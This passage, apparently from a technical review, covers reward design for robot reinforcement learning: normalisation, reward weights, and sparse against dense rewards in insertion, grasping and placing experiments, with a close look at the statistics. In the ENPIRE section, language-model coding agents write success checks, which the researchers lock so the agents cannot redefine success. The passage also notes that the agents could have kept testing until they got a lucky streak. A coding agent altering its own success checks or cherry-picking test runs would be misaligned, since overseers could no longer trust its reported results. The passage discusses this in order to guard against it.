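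Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. With limits of −1 and 1, it leaves a 0-or-1 reward unchanged but can ruin a dense one. If the reward is the negative distance to the target in millimetres, distances of 50 and 10 both give −1, so the arm gets no credit for moving closer. Clipping also reduces a success bonus of 100 to 1 but leaves a hovering reward of 0.9 per step unchanged, so the arm can again earn more by hovering than by finishing the task.

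### Rescaling inside the critic

PopArt leaves the rewards alone and normalises the critic's targets. The network predicts a normalised value n, and the algorithm recovers

Q = σ·n + μ

from the running average μ and spread σ of the targets. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that Q stays the same, which avoids the sudden jumps that a new scale would otherwise cause. In the Catch experiment, PopArt raised A2C's score with thousandfold rewards from 0.002 to 0.996, but it didn't help with the tiny ones. A fixed entropy bonus would be enough to cause that failure, since PopArt restores the original size of Q and the bonus can still outweigh it.

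A categorical critic predicts a probability for each value in a fixed set. Its gradient for each value is the difference between two probabilities, so a huge target can't produce a huge update. SimbaV2 and XQCfD both use a categorical critic, with 101 values in XQCfD, and replacing it with a squared error lowered SimbaV2's average score to 0.846. *XQC* (2025), the algorithm that XQCfD extends, combines a categorical critic with normalisation inside the network. The engineer must choose the range of values in advance. If it is too narrow, the critic can't distinguish good returns from very good ones. If it runs from −100 to 100 with 101 evenly spaced values, all the returns of a 0-or-1 task fall between two neighbouring values.

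Some critics also compress their targets. The update rule that Haomin Luo studied, Disco103, uses

f(x) = sign(x)·(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001·x,

which turns 1 into 0.42 and 100 into 9.1. The critic learns to predict f(x), and the algorithm reverses the formula afterwards. This makes large returns manageable but undervalues risky actions. If a movement leads to a return of 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, the average compressed target is 4.6, which converts back to about 30 instead of 50. The arm would prefer a certain 40. For returns of 1 and 0, the result is 0.46 instead of 0.5, so a binary reward suffers much less.

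Other recent algorithms normalise values within each training batch. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) does this to handle tasks with different reward scales. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that, in a related method, small batches make the statistics noisy and normalising changes the direction of the policy's update. The risk is greatest before the first success, when the critic's values differ only by chance and normalising magnifies those differences.

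The choice of what to divide by also matters. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) compares ways to scale the critic's values against the other term in the policy's objective. With one weight for all ten test environments, the best average score was 49.3 when the algorithm divided by the average size of the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour), 29.5 when it divided by the average size of Q, and 24.5 without normalisation. When the algorithm didn't divide by the advantage, the best weight varied up to a hundredfold between environments.

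The magnitude of Q is a poor guide for setting the reward scale because adding a constant to Q changes its magnitude without changing which actions are better. With a discount factor of 0.99, a terminal reward of 1 gives a value of 0.90 ten steps from success, and wasting a step lowers the value by 1% of its magnitude. At the same point, a minimum-time reward of −1 per step gives a value of −9.6, and wasting a step lowers the value by 9% of its magnitude. The two rewards rank every successful attempt identically, but dividing by the magnitude of Q gives the second about nine times as much influence on the policy.

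Another option is to rescale only the critic's updates. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the critic's loss by the variance of its values in each batch, which changes the size of the gradient but not the values the critic is meant to learn. Normalising signals inside the network can matter even more. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a critic without this normalisation failed almost completely on a simulated peg insertion at all four residual action sizes tested, while two forms of normalisation worked well.

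### Checking the weights on stored attempts

Since no normaliser chooses the weights, the engineer has to test them, and most of that testing doesn't need the robot to move:

1. Store the raw measurements at every step (positions, forces, the success signal and the reason the episode ended), and log each reward term separately.
2. Collect a few attempts of each kind: successes, timeouts, jams and safety stops.
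3. Add up each term over each attempt, with discounting, and compare the totals.
4. If a failure outranks a success, change one weight, recompute the rewards on the same attempts and compare again.
5. Set the overall scale last, by multiplying the whole sum by one number that suits the critic's range and the temperature.

The next table shows such a comparison for illustrative plug insertions. The reward is −d/50 for a distance of d millimetres, −0.1 per newton of force, and 1 for success. The discount factor γ is 0.99. In every attempt, the robot spends the first 30 steps approaching the socket.

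| Attempt | Distance | Force | Success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes with 20 N for 10 steps and succeeds | −13.7 | −14.1 | 0.7 | −27.2 |
| Hovers 12 mm from the seat until step 200 | −27.6 | 0 | 0 | −27.6 |
| Jams and presses with 5 N until step 200 | −25.1 | −30.3 | 0 | −55.4 |
| Hits the casing with 60 N and trips the force limit | −13.2 | −4.4 | 0 | −17.6 |

The attempt that rams the casing scores highest under this reward, even though neither the distance weight nor the force weight looks unreasonable by itself. The insertion barely beats hovering, because it loses almost as many points on force as the 14 it gains on distance.

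Cutting the force weight to 0.01 raises the insertion's score to −14.5, but the safety stop's score rises to −13.6 and remains higher. With the original force weight and a success reward of 20, the insertion scores −14.5 and the stop stays at −17.6. Any success reward above about 15 makes the insertion score higher than the stop. A separate penalty for safety stops would also work, and would leave a larger margin if the arm sometimes fails while pushing.

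If the arm could have continued past the time limit, the total for a timed-out episode needs a correction, because the recorded rewards stop at the limit. In this example, hovering forever would lower the total by another 3.2. If the critic's targets include entropy, the table should also include α times the entropy.

Recomputing rewards for stored attempts takes seconds, so the engineer can rank all 27 combinations of three weights this way instead of spending 40 hours on the robot. The engineer can then train with only the one or two combinations that look best.

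Stored attempts can reveal only the exploits they contain. A new weight may reward behaviour that no earlier policy tried, so the first robot run after a change needs close watching. Changing only one weight between runs makes it easier to trace new behaviour to its cause. But runs with identical weights can still turn out differently, so a small improvement after a change may be luck.

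## Evidence from insertion and assembly

Few experiments have compared sparse and dense rewards on the same physical arm and the same insertion task. Schoettler and colleagues did so in 2019 with a Sawyer arm and three connectors. The USB plug was the easiest to insert. The D-Sub plug fits more tightly and has several pins to align, and the waterproof Model-E has edges and grooves to line up and needs a hard push.

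The researchers tried a third reward besides the binary reward for a live connection and the dense reward for distance and force. It compared a 32 × 32 grayscale camera image, pixel by pixel, with a picture of the finished insertion, so it needed no position measurement. They tried the binary reward only on the USB plug because it was the only plug whose electrical connection they could detect automatically.

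They trained policies from scratch with two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3. Unlike SAC, TD3 learns a fixed response to each state and adds noise during training. They also ran TD3 with joystick demonstrations, adding a training term that pulled the policy towards the person's movements. Finally, they trained residual policies on top of the hand-written controller that steers towards the stored socket position.

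Each trained policy was tested 25 times with the exact socket position and 25 times with the position shifted by 1 mm. The table gives both success rates, with the exact position first.

| Training | Reward | USB | D-Sub | Model-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Dense | 28% / 20% | 16% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| | Binary, SAC | 16% / 8% | – | – |
| | Binary, TD3 | 44% / 28% | – | – |
| | Image, SAC | 36% / 32% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
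| | Image, TD3 | 28% / 28% | 12% / 12% | 0% / 0% |
| With demonstrations | Binary | 100% / 32% | – | – |
| | Image | 88% / 60% | 52% / 52% | 20% / 20% |
| Residual | Dense | 100% / 84% | 100% / 60% | 100% / 76% |
| | Binary, SAC | 88% / 84% | – | – |
| | Binary, TD3 | 100% / 36% | – | – |
| | Image, SAC | 100% / 80% | 100% / 64% | 100% / 76% |
| | Image, TD3 | 0% / 0% | 52% / 52% | 0% / 0% |
| Controller alone | None | 100% / 60% | 100% / 44% | 52% / 24% |

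### Help mattered more than the reward

The controller and demonstrations each affected the USB results far more than the choice of reward did. With TD3 and the binary reward, demonstrations raised success at the exact position from 44% to 100%.

For policies trained from scratch, the largest gap between the binary and dense rewards was 44% against 28%, or 11 successes against 7. If both policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in about 38% of such comparisons.

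The comparison also depends on the algorithm. The dense rows aren't labeled with one, but they probably come from SAC, since the paper presents SAC as the default and TD3 as the alternative. If so, the dense reward did slightly better than the binary one, with 28% against 16% from scratch and 100% against 88% with the controller. These gaps are also small enough to be due to chance.

Schoettler and colleagues conclude that the sparse reward gave substantially better final performance on the USB plug, but their success rates don't support this. Averaged over the two algorithms, policies trained from scratch succeeded in 30% of tests with the sparse reward and 28% with the dense reward. The researchers may have had their learning curves in mind, which plot the final distance to the goal. They also describe success rates in the sparse setting as very high for all methods, but this is true only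 of the methods that had help.

At the exact position, the controller alone seated the USB plug every time, so the residual policies could not improve on its success rate. The shifted position is a better test, since the controller alone succeeded only 60% of the time. With SAC, the residual policy reached 84% there under both the binary and the dense reward. This improvement, from 15 successes to 21, could still be luck, because equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in nine.

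The benefit of residual learning is much clearer on the Model-E connector. With the dense reward, successes rose from 13 to 25 at the exact position and from 6 to 19 at the shifted one. The text gives 16 successes for the shifted position, but the table's 76% corresponds to 19. There is no result with the sparse binary reward for this connector, so we can't tell whether that reward would have worked as well on a harder insertion.

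With the shifted position, the algorithm mattered more than the reward. With the binary reward, the residual policy's success rate fell from 100% to 36% when trained with TD3 but stayed at 84% when trained with SAC. The policy trained with demonstrations, which also used TD3, fell from 100% to 32%. Schoettler and colleagues suggest that TD3 quickly learns to repeat one successful path, whereas SAC keeps varying its movements and so learns to correct small errors. TD3's commands also drifted towards the largest movements allowed. On the USB plug, the TD3 residual policy trained on images never succeeded, although its underlying controller could do the task perfectly.

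### What a perfect score can prove

A policy that succeeds in 25 of 25 tests may still fail fairly often. If its true success rate is p and the tests are independent, it passes all n tests with probability pⁿ. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this probability is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/n).

For n = 25, the bound is 86%. The next table shows the bound for other numbers of tests and how far a single failure lowers it.

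| Number of tests | Lower bound, no failures | Lower bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 55% |
| 20 | 83% | 75% |
| 25 | 86% | 80% |
| 50 | 93% | 89% |
| 100 | 96% | 95% |

A factory that needs 99% reliability would have to see about 370 successes in a row before the lower bound reached that level.

Intermediate scores are even less certain. The 95% interval is 12% to 49% for 7 successes out of 25, 24% to 65% for 11, and 69% to 97% for 22. The USB experiment can therefore rule out a large disadvantage for the binary reward when the arm has a good controller, but it can't show which reward is better.

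These intervals cover only luck during the tests, and leave out differences between training runs.

### The dense formula as printed

The USB comparison has another weakness. The printed dense reward appears to peak about 4.5 mm short of the goal, but the arm may have learned from a different formula. Leaving out the force term, and measuring the distance u from the goal along one axis in metres, the printed reward is

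r = −100·u − 0.002 / (u + ε).

It is highest where the slopes of the two terms cancel:

u = √(0.002 / 100) − ε ≈ 4.5 mm − ε.

Schoettler and colleagues specify only that ε is positive and much smaller than 1. If ε was 1 mm, the reward is highest 3.5 mm from the goal. If it was 5 mm or more, the reward is highest at the goal itself. A plus sign in front of the second term would also remove the problem, because closeness would then earn a bonus.

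The results don't show which version the arm learned from. The dense reward raised success on the Model-E connector from the controller's 52% to 100%, which would be surprising if the reward had favoured stopping short. However, only final distances above 10 mm count as failed insertions in the learning curves, so a plug resting 4.5 mm from the goal might have gone unnoticed.

Anyone reusing this reward should first check the sign and the value of ε in the original code. Without that check, the 28% from-scratch result is weak evidence about distance rewards in general.

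### An image that hides depth

During training from scratch, the policy sometimes exploited the image reward by moving the plug down in front of the socket or behind it. A single camera view contains little information about depth, so a plug at the right height looked much like an inserted one. The arm therefore received a better reward without bringing the plug near the opening.

The residual policies didn't do this, because the controller kept the plug centred over the socket, which made the arm unlikely to reach the wrong position. The reward would still have favoured that position, so a policy with enough freedom to override its controller could rediscover the exploit.

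A second camera at a right angle would make the two positions look different, and the electrical signal avoids the problem altogether.

### Lowering a peg beside the hole

Exact positions don't prevent this kind of exploit. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a version of it in simulation, where the reward used the true position of every part. They first used a keypoint reward, which compares four points along the peg's axis with their target positions. When the policy couldn't get the peg into a tight hole, it put the peg down beside the block containing the hole, which brought the peg close to its final height and reduced the average distance between the points and their targets.

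Their replacement splits the error into sideways distance d_xy, rotation d_R about the insertion axis and height d_z. Each error becomes a score that is highest at zero:

g(d) = 1 / (e^(k·d) + b + e^(−k·d)).

For the hexagonal peg, k is 50, with distances in metres and angles in radians. The constant b is 2 for sideways distance and rotation, and 1 for height. The main part of the reward is

r = 2.5·g(d_xy) + 2.5·g(d_R) + 2.5·m·g(d_z),

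where the gate m is e^(−100·d_xy) when the rotation error is below 1 degree and zero otherwise. The gate means that the peg earns little for being low unless it is also near the hole's axis. The full reward adds three bonuses of 1 per step, for entering the hole, getting about halfway in and nearly reaching the bottom, and subtracts small penalties for large or abrupt movements.

The next table applies the formula to an illustrative hole 25 mm deep, with the peg correctly rotated and the movement penalties left out.

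| Position of the peg | Distance to its final position | Reward without the gate | Reward with the gate | With the gate and bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred at the opening | 25 mm | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| At the final height, 20 mm to one side | 20 mm | 1.95 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Centred, halfway in | 12.5 mm | 1.98 | 1.98 | 3.98 |
| Fully inserted | 0 mm | 2.08 | 2.08 | 5.08 |

A reward based only on distance is higher for a peg beside the hole than for one at the opening, and the new formula without its gate gives the same order. The gate reverses this order. The bonuses then make the reward for each stage of the insertion considerably larger than for the stage before, although they could also let the robot collect more reward by waiting if success ended the episode.

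The gate only guides the peg roughly. At 1 mm from the axis, it still allows 90% of the height reward, but the hole used in the reward comparison has a clearance of 0.1 mm. The policy therefore has to find the final alignment by exploring and sensing contact.

Ma and colleagues compared the rewards on the hexagonal peg, with three training runs per reward. They used PPO, an algorithm that learns from fresh attempts instead of a replay buffer. One version of the keypoint reward set the target 20 mm above the real one for the first half of training. The table gives the average success rate at the end of training.

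| Reward | With fingertip force sensing | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoint distance | near 0% | 0% |
| Keypoint distance, easier target first | 96.5% | 45.9% |
| Gated reward | 98.2% | 70.8% |

With force sensing, the gated reward did about as well as the keypoint reward combined with initial training on an easier target, and it didn't need that extra stage. Without force sensing, the gated reward did much better. The comparison covers only dense rewards, so it shows how much the form of a dense reward matters but provides no evidence about sparse ones.

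The policies also worked on a Franka arm without further training. The test pegs had a clearance of 0.02 mm, and each shape had 20 trials. With force sensing, the arm inserted the circular and hexagonal pegs every time, the triangular one 17 times and the L-shaped one 18 times. Without force sensing, it succeeded 15, 10, 14 and 6 times, in the same order. Both sets of policies needed the hole's position, which a person supplied by guiding the arm to the hole by hand.

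Ma and colleagues then tested one policy, trained only on the simulated hexagonal peg, on eight new tasks, including USB plugs, power connectors and gears. It succeeded in 152 of 160 trials. This is strong evidence that a dense reward can produce useful insertion policies, and training in simulation avoided the measurements that such a reward usually requires on a real robot.

### A sparse reward on top of a simulated controller

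A sparse reward can also train insertion policies in simulation if a controller performs most of the task. In *Integrating Model-based Control and RL for Sim2Real Transfer of Tight Insertion Policies*, Marougkas, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) gave a fixed positive reward for a complete insertion and a penalty when two parts overlapped. They added the penalty because their simulator lets solid objects pass into each other, which the policy could have exploited.

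Their controller is a potential field, a rule that assigns a direction of movement to every position of the plug. The field moves the plug directly and adds nothing to the reward, so it is unrelated to potential-based shaping. It pulls the plug to a straight path above the socket and then down into it. The field also pushes the plug away when it is very close to the socket's surface, and pushes harder the closer the plug gets.

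The controller works well when it is given accurate part positions. Marougkas and colleagues trained a residual policy to compensate for errors in those positions. Training started with exact positions and almost no residual movement. The algorithm increased both the position noise and the size of the residual movements when the success rate rose above 75%, and reduced them when the rate fell below 50%. The policy therefore kept receiving rewards as the task became harder.

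The table shows what each part contributed in simulation. The small parts have a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm, and the large parts are 50 mm wide with a clearance of about 0.1 mm.

| Policy | Small parts, up to 1 mm of noise | Small parts, up to 5 mm | Large parts, up to 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 99.8% | 3.3% | 46.5% |
| Controller and residual policy | 100% | 97.7% | 61.1% |
| With gradually increasing noise | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.9% |

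The 61.1% is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. A spread that wide means some runs learned the task almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Someone who trained only one policy could have reported a very high or very low success rate, and testing that policy more times would not have revealed the variation between runs. With the gradual increase in noise, the standard deviation fell to 1.9 points.

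Marougkas and colleagues compared their sparse-reward method with *IndustReal* (2023), which trained insertion policies in simulation with a dense reward. The dense reward measures how well the plug's surface lines up with its target, so it can handle both symmetric and asymmetric parts. With up to 1 mm of noise on the small parts, the sparse method had a success rate of 96.1% and the dense method 88.6%. On the large parts, the rates were 98.3% and 27.1%. The sparse method trained in two to three hours on one graphics processor, compared with a reported 8 to 10 hours for *IndustReal*.

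These differences can't be attributed to the reward. Only the sparse method had a controller that could nearly solve the task by itself. The sparse method also tracked the plug, while *IndustReal* tracked the end of the arm, and the two methods introduced harder conditions in different ways. The experiments didn't include a residual policy trained on the same controller with a dense reward, which would have isolated the reward's effect.

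A physical Kuka arm tried to insert each part ten times at each clearance (2, 1 and 0.1 mm). It inserted the large cylinder every time, but the triangular part only 6, 6 and 3 times, respectively. With five household objects that it hadn't trained on, it succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. It plugged in a three-prong charger in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 7 of 10 reported for *IndustReal*, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

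The sparse and gated approaches both produced policies that transferred to real arms, so neither type of reward is essential for transfer. In the gated approach, more of the engineering goes into the reward, which for the hexagonal peg has 16 weights and other constants, plus five bonus thresholds. The sparse reward has two numbers to choose, but that approach also takes work on the controller, the noise schedule and the 3D models of the parts.

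Their robustness figures aren't comparable either. Marougkas and colleagues drew new position noise at every time step, so a policy with memory can average much of it away. Uniform noise of up to 5 mm in either direction has a standard deviation of 2.9 mm, and averaging 30 independent readings reduces that to 0.5 mm. A real calibration error stays constant throughout an attempt. Ma and colleagues trained with both constant and changing errors, and tested errors of up to 3 mm on the real hexagonal peg. The policy with force sensing succeeded in 38 of 45 trials, and the one without it in 31.

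### Success checks written by coding agents

Someone still has to write the success check for a binary reward on real hardware. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave this job to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. A person supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and the agents wrote a check that separated them as accurately and quickly as possible.

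For pin insertion, the reward was 1 if the pin was fully inserted and held in place, and 0 otherwise. The agents' check combined the alignment of the pin in the camera image, the depth calculated from the joint angles, and an estimate of the contact force. A pin beside its socket might pass one of these tests but is unlikely to pass all three.

The agents also wrote programs to reset the task. Before each attempt, the robot picked up a pin and held it over the hole, so training concentrated on the difficult part. A person reviewed the checks and resets, and the researchers then locked them so that the agents couldn't change the definition of success while improving the policy. Breaking a safety limit ended the attempt as a failure and triggered a reset.

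In the next phase, the agents worked without human help. They rewrote the training code and tried imitation, reinforcement learning and combinations of the two. Each robot in a fleet had its own agent, and the agents copied successful changes from one another. The largest highlighted improvement, 10.8 percentage points, came from adding a term that kept the policy close to demonstrated behaviour.

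The goal was 50 successes in a row. One robot took more than an hour and a half to approach a perfect success rate. Eight robots took about 40 minutes, but used over five robot-hours in total.

Fifty successes in a row give a lower bound of 93% on the true success rate only if the number of tests was fixed in advance, but the agents could keep testing until they got such a run. A policy with a true success rate of 95% has about an 8% chance of passing 50 tests in a row, but an 80% chance of passing every test in at least one of 20 separate sets of 50. A fresh set of tests after training would avoid this bias.

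Xiao and colleagues also allowed eight retries within an attempt, which makes the success rate much higher than it would be with a single push. If each push succeeded 44% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of eight pushes would succeed 99% of the time. Real retries aren't independent, since a policy can learn from where the last push failed or get stuck repeating it. The researchers count recovery as part of the skill, which is reasonable for a factory that has time for it, but their success rates aren't comparable to those from tests that allow only one push.

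The difficulty of the task is also unclear. In one place the paper describes the holes as 4 mm in diameter, and in another as having a 4 mm clearance. A 4 mm diameter is more plausible, because a 4 mm gap around a pin would require little precision, but the actual clearance is unknown.

The experiment shows that coding agents can produce a success check good enough to train on. It doesn't show whether a binary reward was the best choice, because it didn't compare the agents' pin policies with policies trained on a dense reward. The same automated check provided the training reward and scored the policies, so an error in it could have raised both the reward and the reported success rate.

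### Comparisons that change only the reward

Most of these experiments changed several things at once. The table lists what differed besides the reward.

| Experiment | Rewards | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Schoettler and colleagues, USB | Binary and dense | Few or none, if the dense policies used SAC |
| Schoettler and colleagues, images | Image and dense | The policy saw images instead of positions and forces |
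| Ma and colleagues, simulation | Keypoint and gated, both dense | None when both used the final target throughout |
| Marougkas and colleagues against *IndustReal* | Sparse and dense | Controller, inputs and order of training |
| Xiao and colleagues, pins | Binary only | No comparison of rewards |

The USB experiment is the only one in the table that compares a binary reward with a dense one on hardware while changing almost nothing else, but its results are too uncertain to show which is better. In simulation, Vecerik and colleagues found little difference between sparse and shaped rewards once the arm had demonstrations, while AlphaNIST's binary reward did far better than its dense one in a policy shared across many parts. In the physical peg test in *Beyond Pixels*, adding a potential to a sparse reward improved results, but the arm had only five demonstrations and no corrections. The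 value of a dense reward on insertion therefore seems to depend mainly on how much other help the arm has, such as demonstrations and corrections, and on whether the reward leads it to the opening or just to the right height.

A better hardware comparison would need much more time for training than for testing. An engineer would need about 140 tests of each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 28% and 44%. At 20 seconds per test, all 280 tests would take just over an hour and a half. The tests should be spread over several training runs, with the same demonstrations or controller for both rewards. Five runs per reward at an hour and a half each would take 15 hours, and more runs would be necessary if their results varied as widely as those of the residual policies trained without a gradual increase in noise.

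## Evidence from grasping, placing and longer tasks

A binary reward suits grasping better than insertion. A hand can pick up an object from many positions, so an untrained arm sometimes succeeds by chance, and a camera can confirm that the gripper is holding something. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) relied on both advantages in *QT-Opt*, where seven robot arms learned from camera images to pick objects out of bins. An attempt earned 1 if the gripper ended up holding an object and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 for each step before the last.

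The arms started with a simple scripted policy that succeeded in 15% to 30% of attempts. At 15%, 19 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A plug that lands at random and goes in 0.25% of the time would need about 1,200 attempts for the same chance. The 580,000 recorded grasps therefore mostly served to make grasping reliable on unfamiliar objects. A policy trained on those grasps alone picked up new objects 87% of the time, and training on 28,000 more grasps made by the policy itself raised this to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues didn't train a version with a dense reward, so nobody knows whether one would have needed fewer grasps.

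### Several sparse rewards for one task

Chance successes are much rarer in stacking, because the arm has to grasp something first. Suppose random movements lift a brick in 2% of attempts, and a lifted brick lands on another one 5% of the time. The arm would then stack the bricks once in 1,000 attempts. If it could already lift the brick 90% of the time, it would stack them about once in 22 attempts.

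Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) built a method around this idea in *Learning by Playing*. The method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X), is unrelated to soft actor-critic. It gives the arm several sparse rewards, some for simple events such as touching or moving a brick and one for the task itself. Each reward has its own policy. A scheduler selects which policy controls the arm for the next part of an episode, and every policy learns from all the recorded data. If the lifting policy drops one brick on top of another, the stacking policy can learn from that success.

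When Popov and colleagues combined their stage rewards into one, the arm sometimes held on to the first brick instead of stacking it. SAC-X also avoids this problem, because its stacking policy earns nothing for holding a brick. The engineer still has to write a check for each event, but doesn't have to balance the rewards against each other. A physical Jaco arm trained with SAC-X learned to lift and place an object without demonstrations.

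### Dense, sparse and combined rewards for placing

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting*, compared a dense reward, a sparse reward and a combination of the two. Their system, KAGI, asks the vision-language model GPT-4o to plan a path for the gripper. The model sees the scene from above with a 6 × 6 grid drawn over it, and from the side with lines that mark height. It answers with a sequence of grid squares and heights. At every step, the system finds the point on the path nearest to the gripper and measures the distance d, in pixels, to the point after it. The combined reward is

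r = 1 if a classifier detects success, and 0.5·(1 − tanh(λ·(d − φ))) otherwise,

where λ and φ determine how quickly the reward falls with distance.

A simulated arm had to sort objects into the correct bins. Over three training runs per reward, the combined reward gave the highest average success rate, the sparse reward came second and the dense reward alone came last. Lee and colleagues conclude that the dense reward guides learning but doesn't separate real successes from movements that look like them. It depends on the gripper's position, so an arm that follows the path with an empty gripper scores as well as one carrying the object.

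The formula may also have caused arms to get stuck just before the midpoint between two squares, much as a plug can get stuck beside its socket under a plain distance reward. The simulated images are 100 pixels wide, so neighbouring squares are about 17 pixels apart. With λ = 0.1 and φ = 15, an arm just short of the midpoint is about 8 pixels from its target and earns 0.79. Once it crosses the midpoint, its target moves one square further on. If the path is straight, the distance jumps to 25 pixels and the reward falls to 0.12.

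Lee and colleagues compared only the sparse and combined rewards on a physical WidowX arm. Both policies started with the same kind of pretraining on a public robot dataset and demonstrations of the task. The arm then practised for 30,000 steps when pretraining included 100 demonstrations, and for 45,000 steps when it included 20. Each figure in the table comes from 20 tests.

| Task | Sparse, 100 demonstrations | Combined, 100 | Sparse, 20 | Combined, 20 |
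|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering a cube under a cloth | 80% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Sweeping almonds across a tray | 70% | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| Putting a spatula on a plate | 45% | 65% | 30% | 60% |
| Stacking two small cubes | 25% | 45% | 15% | 40% |

With 100 demonstrations, the combined reward produced 54 successes in 80 tests and the sparse reward produced 44. Two equally good policies would show a gap that large about one time in ten. With 20 demonstrations, the totals were 51 and 30, a gap that chance would produce only about once in 1,000 comparisons. The dense reward helped most when the robot had few demonstrations, as the potential did in the peg experiment from *Beyond Pixels*.

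Part of that benefit may have come from compensating for an unreliable success classifier. The classifier was trained on the same demonstrations, plus a few failures, and was much less accurate with fewer examples. To reduce false positives, Lee and colleagues queried it with four versions of the question and gave the reward only if all four answers were yes. They still blame the classifier for much of the sparse policy's poor progress. The gap might have been smaller with a reliable sensor instead.

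The dense reward also changed how the robot did the task. The sparse policy often dropped the spatula onto the plate from a height, while the combined policy lowered it, as in the demonstrations. Both count as successes, so the table doesn't show this difference.

Following the planned path directly sometimes worked better than using it for reinforcement learning. MOKA, an earlier system, plans the movement with a similar model and then carries it out. When people put the objects back precisely, MOKA had success rates of 60% to 100% and beat the policy trained on the combined reward on all four tasks. When the objects were slightly out of place, MOKA's success rates fell to between 15% and 65%, and the trained policy did better on every task. A workshop that holds its parts in fixtures may not need to train a policy.

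### A progress score for a frozen model

*DenseReward* tested a learned progress score on a Franka arm that could already do part of the task. The arm ran π0, a vision-language-action model that produces movements by gradually refining random noise. The researchers left π0's weights unchanged and used DSRL to train a small policy that chooses the noise. This keeps the arm close to movements that π0 learned from demonstrations.

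The sparse version gave −1 per step and no penalty on the step that completed the task. The dense version added a progress estimate p, between 0 and 1:

r = −1 + p on ordinary steps, and p on the step that completes the task.

Waiting still lowers the total reward, because the reward stays negative until the task is done. But at p = 0.9, each wasted step subtracts 0.1 instead of 1, so the incentive to finish quickly is weaker.

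| Task | DSRL with the sparse reward | DSRL with the progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Putting a ball in a basket | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Across the tasks, the two methods succeeded in 10 and 15 of their 20 tests. Equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that the score helps. The score is also imprecise on real video. Its average error was 0.08 on the project's own simulated scenes but 0.26 on recordings from DROID, a dataset of real robot attempts. That is about a quarter of the whole task, although the other reward models in the comparison did worse.

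In a simulated test, *DenseReward* used a different formula that is easy to reuse. The robot received 1 for success and, after every five steps, a progress score multiplied by 5/T, where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. The progress rewards can then add up to at most 1 over a full episode, so without discounting, an arm can't earn more by waiting than by finishing. Success rates during training were similar to or better than those with the sparse reward alone.

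### Partial progress without a finished task

Chopra and colleagues ran a stricter comparison in simulation, with scenes that their program had rebuilt from photographs. A Franka arm had to lay a banana on a box, stack one box on another, move a marker past a can, or move a box from an upturned bowl to a marked spot. For each task they trained two policies from scratch with PPO and changed only the reward. The sparse reward was 1 if the object was correctly in place on the last step of the episode. The dense reward rose through a series of stages:

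| Stage | Score before penalties |
|---|---|
| Approaching the object | 0 to 1.2 |
| Lining up the gripper | about 1.8 to 3.85 |
| Grasping | 4 to 5 |
| Lifting | 5 to 5.9 |
| Carrying the object over the goal | 6 to 7 |
| Releasing it | 7 to 8 |
| Success | 10 |

Each run lasted three million steps, which would take one physical arm 83 hours. Neither reward produced a complete success in 128 tests per task. But the dense policies learned to reach all four objects, and the banana policy lifted the banana and held it up in 119 of 128 tests. The sparse policies didn't learn to reach any object from its normal starting position.

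The dense reward clearly helped with the early stages, but comparing only success rates would have missed this because both were zero. It also left the banana policy holding an object that it never put down, as sometimes happened in Popov and colleagues' experiments. A robot that lifts the part every time and never places it is no more useful to a factory than one that doesn't move, but it gives an engineer a much better starting point because the remaining problem is easier to find.

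The sparse policies had easier starts in 40% of training episodes, with the hand above the object, already grasping it, or holding it over the goal. But their sparse reward was unusually hard to learn from. It came only at the end of the episode, so with γ = 0.99 and 281 steps, a successful banana placement was worth just 0.06 at the start. Success also required the robot to let go and the object to stay still for a second. AlphaNIST succeeded with a binary reward and easier starts, but its largest run used about 17,000 times as many steps.

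Demonstrations made more difference than either reward. A policy that imitated 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task succeeded in 91% of tests on average. Half of these demonstrations included random disturbances, so the policy could learn to recover. When the demonstrations had no disturbances, imitation succeeded at most 3% of the time.

### Feedback for every action from one outcome

Longer tasks make a single reward at the end harder to use. The robots in *π∗0.6* act 50 times a second, so a 200-second attempt at making an espresso has 10,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end would be worth about 10⁻⁴⁴ at the start. *π∗0.6* therefore drops discounting and counts steps:

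r = 0 on the last step of a successful attempt

r = −C on the last step of a failed attempt

r = −1 on every other step.

C is a large constant. From any point in a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of steps left. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, so nobody has to define how far a shirt is from being folded.

The training method, RECAP, turns these outcomes into feedback on individual actions in four steps:

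1. The robot attempts the task. An operator sometimes takes over to correct it.
2. A value network learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. It learns from how the recorded attempts actually ended, so value doesn't have to spread backwards one step at a time.
3. The system calculates the advantage of each recorded action, which measures how much better or worse the attempt went than expected over the next N steps:

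   A = (sum of the next N rewards) + V(N steps later) − V(now).

4. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, each with a text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works on its own, the label always asks for a positive one.

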